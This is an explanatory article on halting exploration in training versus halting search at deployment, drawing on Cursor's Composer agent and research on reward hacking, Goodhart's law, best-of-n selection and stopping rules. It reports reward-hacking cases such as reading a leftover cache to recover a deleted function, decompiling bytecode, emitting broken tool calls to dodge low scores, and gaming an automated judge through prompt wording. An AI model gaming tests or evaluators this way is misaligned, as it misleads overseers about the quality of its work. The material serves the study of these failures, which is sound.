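# Halting exploration at training time versus halting search at deployment time

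## Three points at which an AI agent can stop searching

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task by repeatedly acting and observing the results. Current agents write software, operate web browsers, play games and control machinery. Getting an agent to behave well takes a lot of search. During training, developers have the agent try many ways of behaving and reinforce those that score well. After release, the agent may compare several options before choosing one. Some developers also keep training the agent after release, using data from its users.

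Any of these searches can stop early, late or not at all. The stopping point may affect whether the agent finds unwanted shortcuts, what else it disturbs while searching, and how it handles conditions its training did not cover. The searches are easy to confuse, so it helps to follow one agent through all of them.

### One coding agent, from training to use

Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, makes a coding agent called Composer. Programmers type requests to it, often terse ones. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example in which a programmer complains that a job reports failure after three attempts, although the second and third succeeded, and asks for a fix. The agent has to read the code, go through the server logs, ignore some unrelated warnings and trace the fault to a build tool that carries an old error over into later attempts. One such run, from the request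 to the final state of the files, is a task, which researchers also call an episode or a rollout.

Composer 2 is built around a language model with about a trillion adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights determine how likely the agent is to take each possible next action, given the request, its earlier actions and their results. The rule they encode is the agent's policy. All users share the same weights, and the agent's behaviour varies because their requests and files differ.

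Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It trained the model further on a large body of code, then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The training software draws a coding problem, has the agent make several separate attempts at it, scores them and shifts the weights so that the actions in the better attempts become more likely. It never trains on the same problem again. The attempts differ because the agent draws its actions at random, with probabilities set by the policy. Exploration means trying varied behaviour in this way to learn what scores well. It ends when the weight updates end, even if the agent still draws its actions at random.

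Cursor presumably wants software that works and that a programmer would be content to maintain. No program can measure this true objective directly, so training relies on a proxy reward, a computable score that stands in for it. Cursor scores correctness, succinctness and conformity to good engineering practice, and adds smaller terms for style and communication, including a penalty for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. The company added some terms only after watching what the agent did. At one stage, the agent began to leave long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal.

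A proxy reward leaves room for exploits, meaning behaviour that scores well in a way the designers did not intend. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes two examples. To make practice problems, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working codebase. The model in training then had to rebuild the feature. The codebase's own tests supplied the reward, but they did not distinguish rebuilding the feature from looking things up. In one case, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type-checker, worked out its format and read off the signature of the deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface.

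Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. They show that, across the set of all policies, including those that randomise, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. A constant reward gives good and bad behaviour the same score. Useful unhackable pairs exist when the set of available policies is finite or contains only policies that never randomise. Their term "reward hacking" covers cases in which the true objective suffers. "Exploit" is slightly broader because it also covers cases in which it doesn't, such as copying a function from a cache, since the copied function may work perfectly well.

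A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not call for and the proxy reward does not count. Suppose a programmer asks Composer how a module works, and the agent starts a background process to find out and never shuts it down. The agent may still answer correctly and score well. Some needless edits do lower the score, because Cursor wants the minimal changes that solve the problem, rewards succinctness, and separately tests whether the agent edits code when it should only answer a question. During training, the agent works inside virtual machines whose internet traffic Cursor filters, which limits the damage, but after release it works on users' actual files.

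A developer can keep updating an agent's weights after release, as Cursor has done with Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor puts a version of the model in front of users, collects billions of tokens of interaction, converts the users' responses into rewards and computes new weights. If the new version shows no significant regression on a set of tests, it replaces the old one. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model explores while serving paying customers, and it can discover exploits there too. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by emitting broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

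### Three switches

Composer's history contains three separate decisions. The first is whether the weights still change after release. If they are frozen, the agent continues to act but its weights stay the same. The second is whether the agent considers more than one option within a task. This within-task search can mean reasoning through alternatives, running the tests and trying again, or generating several complete answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward (best-of-n). None of these methods changes the weights. The third is whether experience from use is fed back into the weights, as in continual learning.

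The switches are not quite independent. The third can be on only if the first is, because experience cannot feed back into weights that never change. But the first can be on without the third, since a company could retrain its model every month on newly written practice problems and never look at what users did with it. Within-task search can be on or off in either case.

| System | Do the weights change after release? | Is there search within a task? | Does use feed back into the weights? |
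|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex controller | No | No | No |
| AlphaGo | No | Yes, a great deal | No |
| Cursor Tab | Yes | Little or none | Yes |
| Composer with real-time training | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows come from a tradition that Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call "train-then-fix" in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Their examples include controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped machines used in fusion research. A reflex controller turns each set of sensor readings straight into a command. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also played with a fixed policy, so its weights didn't change during play either, but it examined many possible continuations of the game before each move.

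Cursor Tab, in the third row, is the opposite of AlphaGo. It suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores, and it has hardly any time to deliberate. But Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and gather the data for the next update.

Training and within-task search influence each other, even where each can be stopped separately. Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to repeat answers it could already produce, which would improve the average attempt but not the best of many. Cursor measured both during Composer 2's training and found that both rose. These results come from the developer's own tests, and they suggest that training widened the range of correct solutions the model could reach through repeated attempts.

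Training can also determine how long the agent searches once it is in use. Composer 2's reward includes a penalty for effort,

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines the length of the agent's output, its tool calls and its turns, and where k and q set the curvature. The penalty rises with effort, but ever more slowly. With k = 1 and q = ½, values picked here only for illustration, the first unit of effort costs about 0.83 and the hundredth about 0.10. An agent trained on such a reward learns to finish easy jobs quickly and to persist with hard ones. Its habit of stopping is then part of the frozen policy, with no outside rule to cut the search off.

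### The distinction in symbols

Behdin and colleagues use a notation, the history process, that makes the difference exact. A history is the sequence of everything the agent has done and observed so far, and H is the set of all finite histories. A policy π takes the agent's current summary of its history and returns a probability for each action. Π is the set of all policies the agent can represent. For a neural network of fixed design, that means every possible setting of the weights. Finally there is the learning rule,

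σ: H → Δ(Π),

which takes a history and returns a probability distribution over policies. In the simplest case it picks out one policy. The policy determines what the agent does next, and the learning rule determines which policy the agent has.

Let h_T be the history up to the moment of release. The agent is frozen if

σ(h_T · h) = π_T for every later history h,

where the dot joins one history to another and π_T is the policy at release. Whatever happens afterwards, the map returns the same policy. Behdin and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network of 64 weights. If the training algorithm shrinks the size of its updates to zero, the network settles on one setting of the weights and its search is over. If the algorithm keeps adjusting the update size and never lets it vanish, the search has no end. Periodic retraining lies in between: σ is constant for months at a time and jumps with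 each new version. The authors go on to argue that an agent which still receives a usable reward after release should keep learning, but the notation does not depend on that argument.

Within-task search does not change σ. In best-of-n with a frozen model, for example, the system draws n candidates from π_T, scores them and acts on the one with the highest score. Raising n from 1 to 100 can change the action completely, but the learning rule still returns π_T before, during and after the task. If the drawing and scoring are counted as part of a larger policy, that policy also stays the same from one task to the next.

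Whether an agent has stopped searching depends on what counts as a policy. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the learning rule, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) prove that any agent can be viewed as switching among the members of some set of simpler agents, and that there are infinitely many such sets. An agent has stopped searching a given set if, from some point on, it behaves exactly like a single member of that set, so the set must be specified before we can say whether the agent has stopped. A frozen language model has stopped searching the settings of its weights. But it still behaves differently after reading an error message than before, so relative to a set of agents that ignore what they have read, it keeps switching.

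This is why learning from context, where a model picks up a pattern from the text in front of it, is a borderline case. Behdin and colleagues accept that it can in principle be treated as continual learning, with the text as a kind of memory, but leave open whether a text window of limited length is enough. Here Π always means the settings of the weights, so an agent with frozen weights that reads, remembers and changes course during a task is searching within the task.

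### Satisficing, and two ways to stop

The idea that a search should end at "good enough" is older than any of these systems. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon objected to economists' model of a decision-maker who ranks every possible outcome and picks the best. He saw no evidence that people facing complex choices do, or could do, the necessary computations. In the simplest version of his alternative, the chooser's aspiration level divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and the chooser examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. Simon named this method satisficing in a companion paper in 1956.

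Simon's standard example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next, so waiting for the best offer is not really an option. In chess, similarly, a player looks for a good move rather than the best one. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position allow about 10^24 legal continuations. By looking only for clearly won positions, he analyzed two middle-game positions with fewer than 100 lines of play each.

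Both examples concern a single decision by a chooser whose habits are already in place. With an AI agent, "stop when it is good enough" could apply at three points, and the rule does not specify which process stops. If it applies to training, Cursor ends the updates once Composer's average score clears some bar, but the released agent might still search each task exhaustively. If it applies within a task, the agent stops editing once the tests pass, but the weights may change again that evening. If it applies to learning from use, Cursor ends the five-hour cycle once users accept enough of the agent's work. Later researchers have built formal satisficing designs for AI agents, and the question of which process stops arises for each of them.

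"Stop" is also ambiguous because there are two kinds of stopping rule. A stop-on-success rule ends the search when a result clears the threshold, and a give-up rule ends it after a set amount of effort even if no result has. An agent can have either rule without the other. Suppose each attempt at fixing a bug has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing the tests. With only a stop-on-success rule, the agent needs ten attempts on average and sometimes far more, and it would never stop on a bug that is impossible to fix. If it also gives up after ten attempts, it ends about 35% of the tasks with one-in-ten odds without a passing fix. Plain best-of-n has a fixed effort and no threshold, so it draws all n candidates even if the first is excellent.

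Simon knew that a search might find nothing satisfactory. His main remedy was to lower the threshold, or aspiration level, when good options prove hard to find, until one meets it. A more persistent chooser widens the range of options first. In the appendix on the house sale, he also considers a last day on which the seller's price is low enough to make a sale certain. Each of these differs from giving up. A seller who lowers the price makes a sale that is satisfactory by the new standard, whereas a coding agent with a fixed threshold and a give-up rule ends with a failed test and can report the failure.

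## The case for freezing the policy after training

A developer who freezes an agent's policy at release knows that customers are using the same policy that was tested. Behdin and colleagues, who reject this arrangement for most deployed agents, note that the developer can test a fixed policy exhaustively before release, catalogue its failures and establish bounds on its performance. Those findings remain true for as long as the policy runs.

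If an agent runs 3,000 independent trial tasks and never deletes a file it should have kept, the developer can be 95% confident that it makes this mistake in fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks of that kind. That bound applies only to the weights that were tested. Composer's five-hour cycle changes the weights more than thirty times a week, so the model tested on Monday is no longer in use on Tuesday, and Cursor has to fit its tests of each new version inside the cycle. Even engineers who have made live learning work find it hard to trust. Lyft's ride-matching system updates itself from the outcomes of its matches, and Behdin and colleagues quote its developers as writing that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult."

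Freezing also keeps exploits from being reinforced. An agent that stumbles on a shortcut during deployment may score well with it, but without a weight update it is no more likely to use the shortcut again. (An update can strengthen only what the agent has actually tried, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner has built a broader argument on this.) If Cursor had frozen Composer's weights, its broken tool calls would have remained an occasional nuisance.

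A low exploit rate at the start of training does not reliably predict a low rate later if training continues. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs in which small language models solved programming problems and could cheat through known loopholes. Some models that cheated more often before training took longer to reach the step at which at least half of their attempts were cheats, while others that had hardly cheated reached it quickly. Repeated runs of the same recipe also gave different results. An exploit rate measured before release is a good forecast for a frozen agent doing similar tasks. These results suggest it is a poor one for an agent that keeps learning, although they come from training runs rather than live use.

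Fixes also last longer when the policy is frozen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop in which a policy exploits its evaluator, people fix the evaluator, and further training adapts the policy to the fixed version. A frozen policy's weights cannot adapt this way, so a filter that catches a known failure this month should still catch it next month.

Freezing the policy does not remove exploits that the agent learned beforehand. "Halting exploration at training time" therefore covers both when the developer ends training and whether they leave the weights unchanged afterwards. A developer could train for far too long and then freeze the policy, or end training early and later resume it on live data.

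### When to end training

Training on a proxy reward often improves performance on the true objective for a while and then worsens it, even as the proxy score continues to rise. This is a form of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Skalse and colleagues had shown that almost any proxy can go wrong somewhere, but left open whether limited optimisation of an imperfect proxy could be safe. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically and uses that explanation to derive a stopping rule.

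When a problem has a finite number of states and actions, we can list how often any policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This list, the occupancy measure η, is a point in space. The policy's expected reward is η · R, the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action. The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomises.

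A reward function is then a direction in this space, and training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. The angle between two rewards measures how far they disagree, after removing any part that cannot affect how they rank policies. At 0°, they rank all policies identically. Below 90°, a policy that starts in the interior and moves straight along the proxy's direction also gains true reward. But eventually it hits a face of the solid. It can still gain proxy reward by moving along the face, but this may reduce the true reward.

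In an invented example with one decision, a coding agent faces a failing test and can patch a shared function, add a special case for the failing input, or change nothing. The proxy rewards for these actions are 3, 5 and 1, and the true rewards are 6, 3 and 0. The agent begins by choosing at random.

| Stage of training | Patch | Special case | No change | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
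| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 | 3 |
| "No change" reaches zero | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 4.33 | 4 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Adding the same amount to all three rewards doesn't change the ranking of policies, so we subtract each reward function's average, leaving (0, 2, −2) for the proxy and (3, 0, −3) for the true reward. The cosine of the angle between them is 6/(√8 × √18) = ½, so the angle is 60°. At first, training moves probability from "no change" to "special case", and both rewards rise. Once "no change" reaches zero probability, training can raise the proxy further only by moving probability from the patch to "special case". The true reward then falls back to 3, so the fully trained agent does no better than one that picks at random.

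Karwowski and colleagues prove that a developer can avoid the fall without knowing the true reward, given an upper bound θ on its angle to the proxy. Training should stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

(J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin(θ) · ‖MR₁‖.

Here J₁ is the expected proxy reward, and MR₁ is the proxy reward with its irrelevant part removed. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved. In the example, ‖MR₁‖ is √8, or about 2.83. The first leg gains 1.33 over a distance of 0.47, a rate of 2.83, and the second gains 0.67 over the same distance, a rate of 1.41. With θ at 60°, the threshold is 2.45. The first rate is above the threshold and the second is below it, so training stops at the peak.

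The rule works because the angles add. The second leg points 60° away from the proxy, and a true reward could lie another 60° away on the proxy's far side, 120° from the leg. Any step more than 90° from a reward reduces that reward, so the test fails exactly when the step's angle to the proxy plus θ exceeds 90°. On the steepest route up the proxy, the rate of gain never rises again after it falls. Stopping when the test first fails therefore gives the best worst-case outcome of any point on the route. The authors expect ordinary training to follow such a route roughly.

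The guarantee has an acknowledged drawback, because the rule can stop training while the true reward is still rising. Suppose the shared function is correct for everyone else who uses it, so that patching it does harm, and the true rewards are 0, 6 and 3. This reward also lies at 60° to the proxy. The true reward is 4 when the rule stops training and would have risen to 6 if training had continued. A developer who knows only the proxy and the angle cannot tell this case from the earlier one.

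In their experiments, covering 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments and rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. The typical loss was close to zero in randomly generated problems and over 40% in a game of walking near a cliff edge. The authors recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

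Setting the bound too high only makes training stop too soon, but setting it too low can void the guarantee. If the developer in the example had set θ to 20°, the threshold would have been 0.97 and training would have run to the end. Nobody can compute the occupancy measure exactly for a large language model, so developers have to estimate the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest comparing the proxy with a slow but trustworthy measure, such as expert judgement. They also propose pausing at the stopping point, getting a better estimate of the true reward, and then resuming. If the estimates converge on the true reward, this process ends at the best policy under that reward.

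### Finding the stopping point in language models

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) later looked for the peak by measurement. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a language model to answer medical questions, with a second model grading its answers against a checklist. With a weak grader, the score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the training reward was still rising. With a strong grader, the benchmark score was still improving at the last checkpoint. Stopping both runs at step 200 would have kept the weak-grader run at its peak but ended the strong-grader run too early.

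*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall, with an independent score on research questions dropping 22 points from its peak. But some runs have no peak. In *Better Call Reward*, a 2026 study of legal reasoning models, the proxy climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed around zero, and the answers grew until they hit the length limit. Stopping that run early would have saved computing time and kept the answers somewhat shorter, but no earlier policy was better.

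A rare exploit can also cause a late fall in answer quality, in a slightly different way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a good answer has a proxy score of 0.62, a mediocre one 0.48 and an exploit 0.64. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is its score and a smaller λ means harder optimisation. Suppose the exploit starts out 20 times rarer than the good answer, a ratio chosen here for illustration. At λ = 0.05, the ratio of good to mediocre answers rises by a factor of 16, and the exploit is still 13 times rarer than the good answer. At λ = 0.005, the exploit is nearly three times as common as the good answer. Moderate training therefore mostly does what the developer wants, and the exploit's small advantage in score decides the outcome only under heavy training.

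How far training can safely go depends on how much the developer knows about the true objective. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that true reward at first grows with the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. Beyond some point it stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data. If people have compared M pairs of answers to train the proxy, the attainable gain grows roughly as

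√min(log M, K),

where K is the divergence allowed. The budget K should therefore grow with log M. A smaller budget leaves gains unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the sensible budget and raises the attainable gain by about 41%. The law fitted their experiments closely, though another model stood in for human judgement.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in an abstract model, under the name "Goldilocks' law". However little information a proxy carries about the true reward, some proxy will improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. An imperfect proxy leads to catastrophe if the agent is sufficiently capable. Ending training early is one way to limit capability, but not the only one.

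Developers also need to know when the peak has arrived, and the simplest method is to stop when a held-out score drops. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a computing service that ends a run after two consecutive drops and keeps the best checkpoint. The service wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, whereas stopping every run at a fixed point cut off 64.5% of them. The training curves were synthetic, with a clear peak built into the bad ones, so real runs could well be harder to tell apart.

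A held-out score can take many resources to compute, and Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs fewer. They have the model write answers with the checklist in view, then compare the probability it gives those answers with and without the checklist. As the model learns the checklist's requirements during training, the two probabilities converge. In all four of their main runs, the measure based on this comparison peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the score from a panel of stronger graders. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a different detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a Llama 2 model. GPT-4 judged the resulting model better than one trained with the usual divergence penalty.

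A stopping signal built on a checklist cannot detect a loss in anything the checklist leaves out. Even with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Deng and colleagues' simulator learns from a few small runs and predicts, before a larger model's run begins, when half of that model's attempts will be exploits. Its median error is 11.3%. By using it to choose the order of practice problems, they trained 96.6% longer before reaching that point. But that point is far too late to stop training, because a developer who froze the policy there would ship an agent that cheats half the time.

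### What freezing leaves running

A frozen agent's behaviour can still change. Wahi compares three ways of adapting a system to a score: changing its weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising stored text such as instructions, examples or memory. Freezing rules out only the first. In Wahi's notation, a model with stored text p answers a request x with probabilities

q₀(y | p, x).

Freezing fixes the function q₀. The developer tested it with some initial text p₀, and customers run it with whatever p has become.

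What the agent reads during a task, such as an error message, affects it only while the text stays in its context window, the text that the model can take into account at once. That adaptation disappears when the task ends and the window empties, unless the agent has saved a note. Suppose it writes in a memory file that a certain slow test can be skipped. In the next task, the frozen agent reads the note and skips the test, and it may keep doing so in every later task, even though nobody has checked this habit.

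Wahi describes a production system in which an automated judge checked a model's explanations of defects. One revision of the stored prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. So an exploit can enter through text and persist there. People can at least read stored text, compare versions and restore an old one, which is much harder with weights. But a short note can have a large effect on behaviour, and people may not be able to predict that effect by reading the note.

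Tools can also change how a frozen agent behaves. An agent with a web browser depends on pages that change daily, and a new permission can allow actions that were impossible during testing. Wahi warns against counting such a change as a small edit to the prompt. If a line of text gives the agent access to a file system that contains the answer key, the change should be judged by that access.

The program around the model also matters, because it decides how many attempts the model gets. A frozen model might cheat the tests in one attempt out of a hundred when faced with a bug it can't fix. A program that runs it until the tests pass, up to 50 times, would then end with a cheat in about 40% of such cases. Testing the model once per task would not reveal this.

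Selecting among candidates at deployment also adds to the optimisation done in training. Best-of-n shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for 100 candidates. A developer who stops training at the edge of a safe optimisation budget and then ships the model with best-of-100 on the same proxy may exceed that budget.

The tested agent is therefore the one that runs only if the developer tests the whole system and freezes the rest of it along with the policy. That means testing with the tools and number of retries used in deployment, and either clearing the memory between tasks or reviewing what goes into it. Clearing the memory would be less convenient for customers, since the agent would have to relearn each project from scratch.

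### Decay and retraining

The main objection to freezing is that the world keeps changing after the policy is frozen. Behdin and colleagues list four kinds of change. The agent's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation system shifts its users' tastes. Conditions change for outside reasons, such as seasons or worn machinery. The goals can change, for instance when a regulator issues a new rule. And the agent meets situations that its training never contained. Even a robot arm that repeats one movement all day, which seems well suited to a fixed policy, loses accuracy as its joints wear. In a small simulation, Behdin and colleagues let friction build up in a pendulum's joint, and the frozen controller eventually failed while one that kept learning coped.

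They conclude that freezing only appears to be the safer choice, because a fixed policy either degrades or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. This is a fair objection to testing an agent once and leaving it running for years. The objection is weaker where conditions are stable or the task has a known solution, and they exempt a checkers program that plays a solved game perfectly.

Defenders of freezing can answer that the developer should retrain from time to time, test the new version as thoroughly as the first, and freeze it again. Performance then declines slowly between releases and recovers with each one. If an agent's success rate falls by one percentage point a month and the developer tolerates a drop of five points, it needs retraining every five months and runs on average 2.5 points below its best. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way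 of learning, but they object that people decide when it happens and what changes, so the agent can improve only as fast as its developers notice a problem. Those who worry mainly about exploits favor freezing in large part because people make those decisions.

Retraining reopens the question of when to stop, and if the new data come from live use, they may contain exploits that scored well. Cursor's five-hour cycle has the same problems, but a longer interval gives people time to review the logs, remove the examples in which an exploit earned the reward, and rerun the 3,000 trial tasks. Meanwhile, customers keep using the old policy, however far its performance has fallen.

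## The case for stopping the search within a task

A frozen policy can still produce an exploit if the agent searches long enough within a task, so an agent with an adequate result should keep it. An answer found after a few attempts is usually typical of the policy the developer tested. If the agent goes on to compare hundreds of answers by proxy reward, it tends to pick one whose proxy reward overstates its quality. A developer can also choose a different stopping point for each kind of task, allowing a long search for a mathematical proof and a short one on a live database. Ending training early doesn't allow this, because it changes the agent's behaviour on every task.

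### Accepting the first answer that passes

Suppose a coding agent makes independent attempts at fixing a bug. Each attempt fixes it honestly with probability s, passes the tests through an exploit with probability p, and otherwise fails. The agent accepts the first attempt that passes. The chance that attempt number k is the first to pass, and is an exploit, is (1 − p − s)^(k−1) · p. Adding this up over every k gives the probability that the accepted answer is an exploit:

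p / (p + s).

With p = 0.00001 and s = 0.2, this is 0.005%, or one task in 20,000. If the agent instead uses best-of-100 with a proxy reward that ranks the exploit above any honest fix, it returns an exploit whenever at least one of the 100 attempts contains one. This happens in about 0.1% of tasks, which is 20 times as often. The agent that stops at the first pass rarely reaches an exploit because it needs only five attempts on average.

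This advantage disappears on hard tasks. The table keeps p at 0.00001 and gives the share of tasks that end in an exploit.

| Honest success per attempt | First pass, no limit | First pass, give up after 100 | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the bug is impossible to fix, an agent with no give-up rule is certain to end with an exploit, after 100,000 attempts on average. The strongest version of the case therefore combines a stop-on-success rule with a give-up rule. With both rules, the agent nearly always reports failure on an impossible task, although any answer it does accept is still an exploit.

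The calculation assumes that p and s stay constant across attempts. But a real agent reads its failed attempts, and may get better at fixing the bug or start looking for a way around the tests. This is why experiments with longer reasoning and with an option to bail out matter.

The same ratio applies to ordinary mistakes that slip past a test. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write short programs until one passed a standard benchmark's unit tests, then ran a more thorough set of hidden tests. Some of the passing programs were wrong, and weaker models had a larger share of these. More attempts cannot lower that share. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models would have been less accurate than GPT-4o was with one.

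Stroebl and colleagues then awarded one point for a correct program and deducted up to eight for a wrong one that passed the tests. Even assuming computing was free, the best limit on attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero, so a developer would do better not to use the model at all.

A limit on attempts can help even when computing is free, because the agent usually doesn't know how hard a task is, and each failure is evidence that it is hard. If the agent knew p and s, another attempt would be worthwhile whenever s exceeded p times the penalty, however many attempts had failed. Suppose instead that half of all bugs are easy, with s = 0.5 and p = 0.01, and half are impossible, with s = 0 and p = 0.05. A correct fix earns one point and a wrong fix loses four. One more attempt gains 0.46 points on average if the bug is easy and loses 0.2 if it is impossible, so the agent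 should continue while the odds that the bug is easy are above 0.43 to 1. The odds start at 1 to 1, then fall to 0.52 after one failure and 0.27 after two, so the agent should give up after two failed attempts.

### Best-of-n and the hacking threshold

To see what best-of-n does to a frozen model, rank every answer the model might give by its proxy score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1 as n grows. The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of that density,

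log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of log u under best-of-n is −1/n. Language models choose from a discrete set of answers. For them the formula is the upper bound mentioned earlier, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves. The bound is 1.4 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

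The divergence grows slowly, but it is an average over all answers, so it can stay small even when a rare answer becomes much more likely. Best-of-n can make any particular answer up to n times as likely, as when 100 candidates raised the exploit's probability from 0.001% to 0.1%. The bound also covers only selection from a fixed model, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* does not extend it to systems that revise their own prompts.

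Whether a larger n does harm depends on how the true reward varies with the proxy rank. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, 2025) compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They define the hacking threshold as the amount of search beyond which the expected true reward falls while the proxy reward and the divergence keep rising. They distinguish four curves for the expected true reward by how the true reward changes at the two ends of the proxy ranking.

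| Curve | True reward near the bottom of the ranking | True reward near the top | Predicted effect of more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Steady gain |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Gain, then loss |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Loss, then gain |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Steady loss |

In an invented example of the hacking curve, an answer at proxy rank u, scaled from 0 to 1, has a true reward of u − ½u²⁰. The true reward rises with the proxy until about the 89th percentile and then falls, so a higher proxy rank means a better answer except near the top. The expected true reward under best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) − n/(2(n + 20)). This is 0.48 for a single draw, peaks at 0.75 with 8 candidates, and drops to 0.57 with 100.

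Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem under which reward hacking is "inevitable", but the theorem is too broad as stated. It says that for any bounded true reward, expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once as the number of candidates grows. If the true reward rises at the bottom of the ranking and falls at the top, a loss must eventually follow. A true reward of u − u²⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰ is a counterexample. It rises at both ends of the ranking, so under the theorem it should give a steady gain. Instead, the expected true reward is 0.64 with 5 candidates, 0.24 with 150 and 0.91 with 10,000, so it turns twice.

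Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version that avoids this problem. The best-of-n curve has no more turns than the curve of true reward against proxy rank. If the true reward has a single peak and falls at the top of the ranking, best-of-n also has a single peak, although it may come at the first draw. The developer can then safely stop at the first n that brings no improvement. If the true reward has more turns, the first peak may not be the highest.

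The tuning method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, HedgeTune, looks for this peak directly. The developer collects a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and solves

∫ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

where r(u) is the true reward at rank u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The left side is the rate at which the expected true reward changes with n, so the solution is the point at which more search stops helping. For the hacking example above it is 7.8, which rounds to 8. HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks among the candidates at random, with a probability that grows with the proxy score.

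In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt and made the proxy wrong only about the answers it scored highest. When those answers made up 5% of the total, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n, starting at around 50 candidates. They also trained small reward models on noisy preferences from a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. Where the true reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. Where the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting gave the proxy no weight.

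The method needs true scores only once, for calibration, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger reward model or a language model judge. An exploit that also earns undeserved high scores from whichever model is used would distort the calibration.

Reward hacking of this sort may be uncommon at moderate n. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models, with 32 candidates per prompt, and found few downturns, all in code generation. This is reassuring for most uses of best-of-n, but less so for coding agents. Results from 32 candidates are also weak evidence about a search through thousands, because a fault confined to the top 0.1% of answers has almost no effect until n approaches 1,000.

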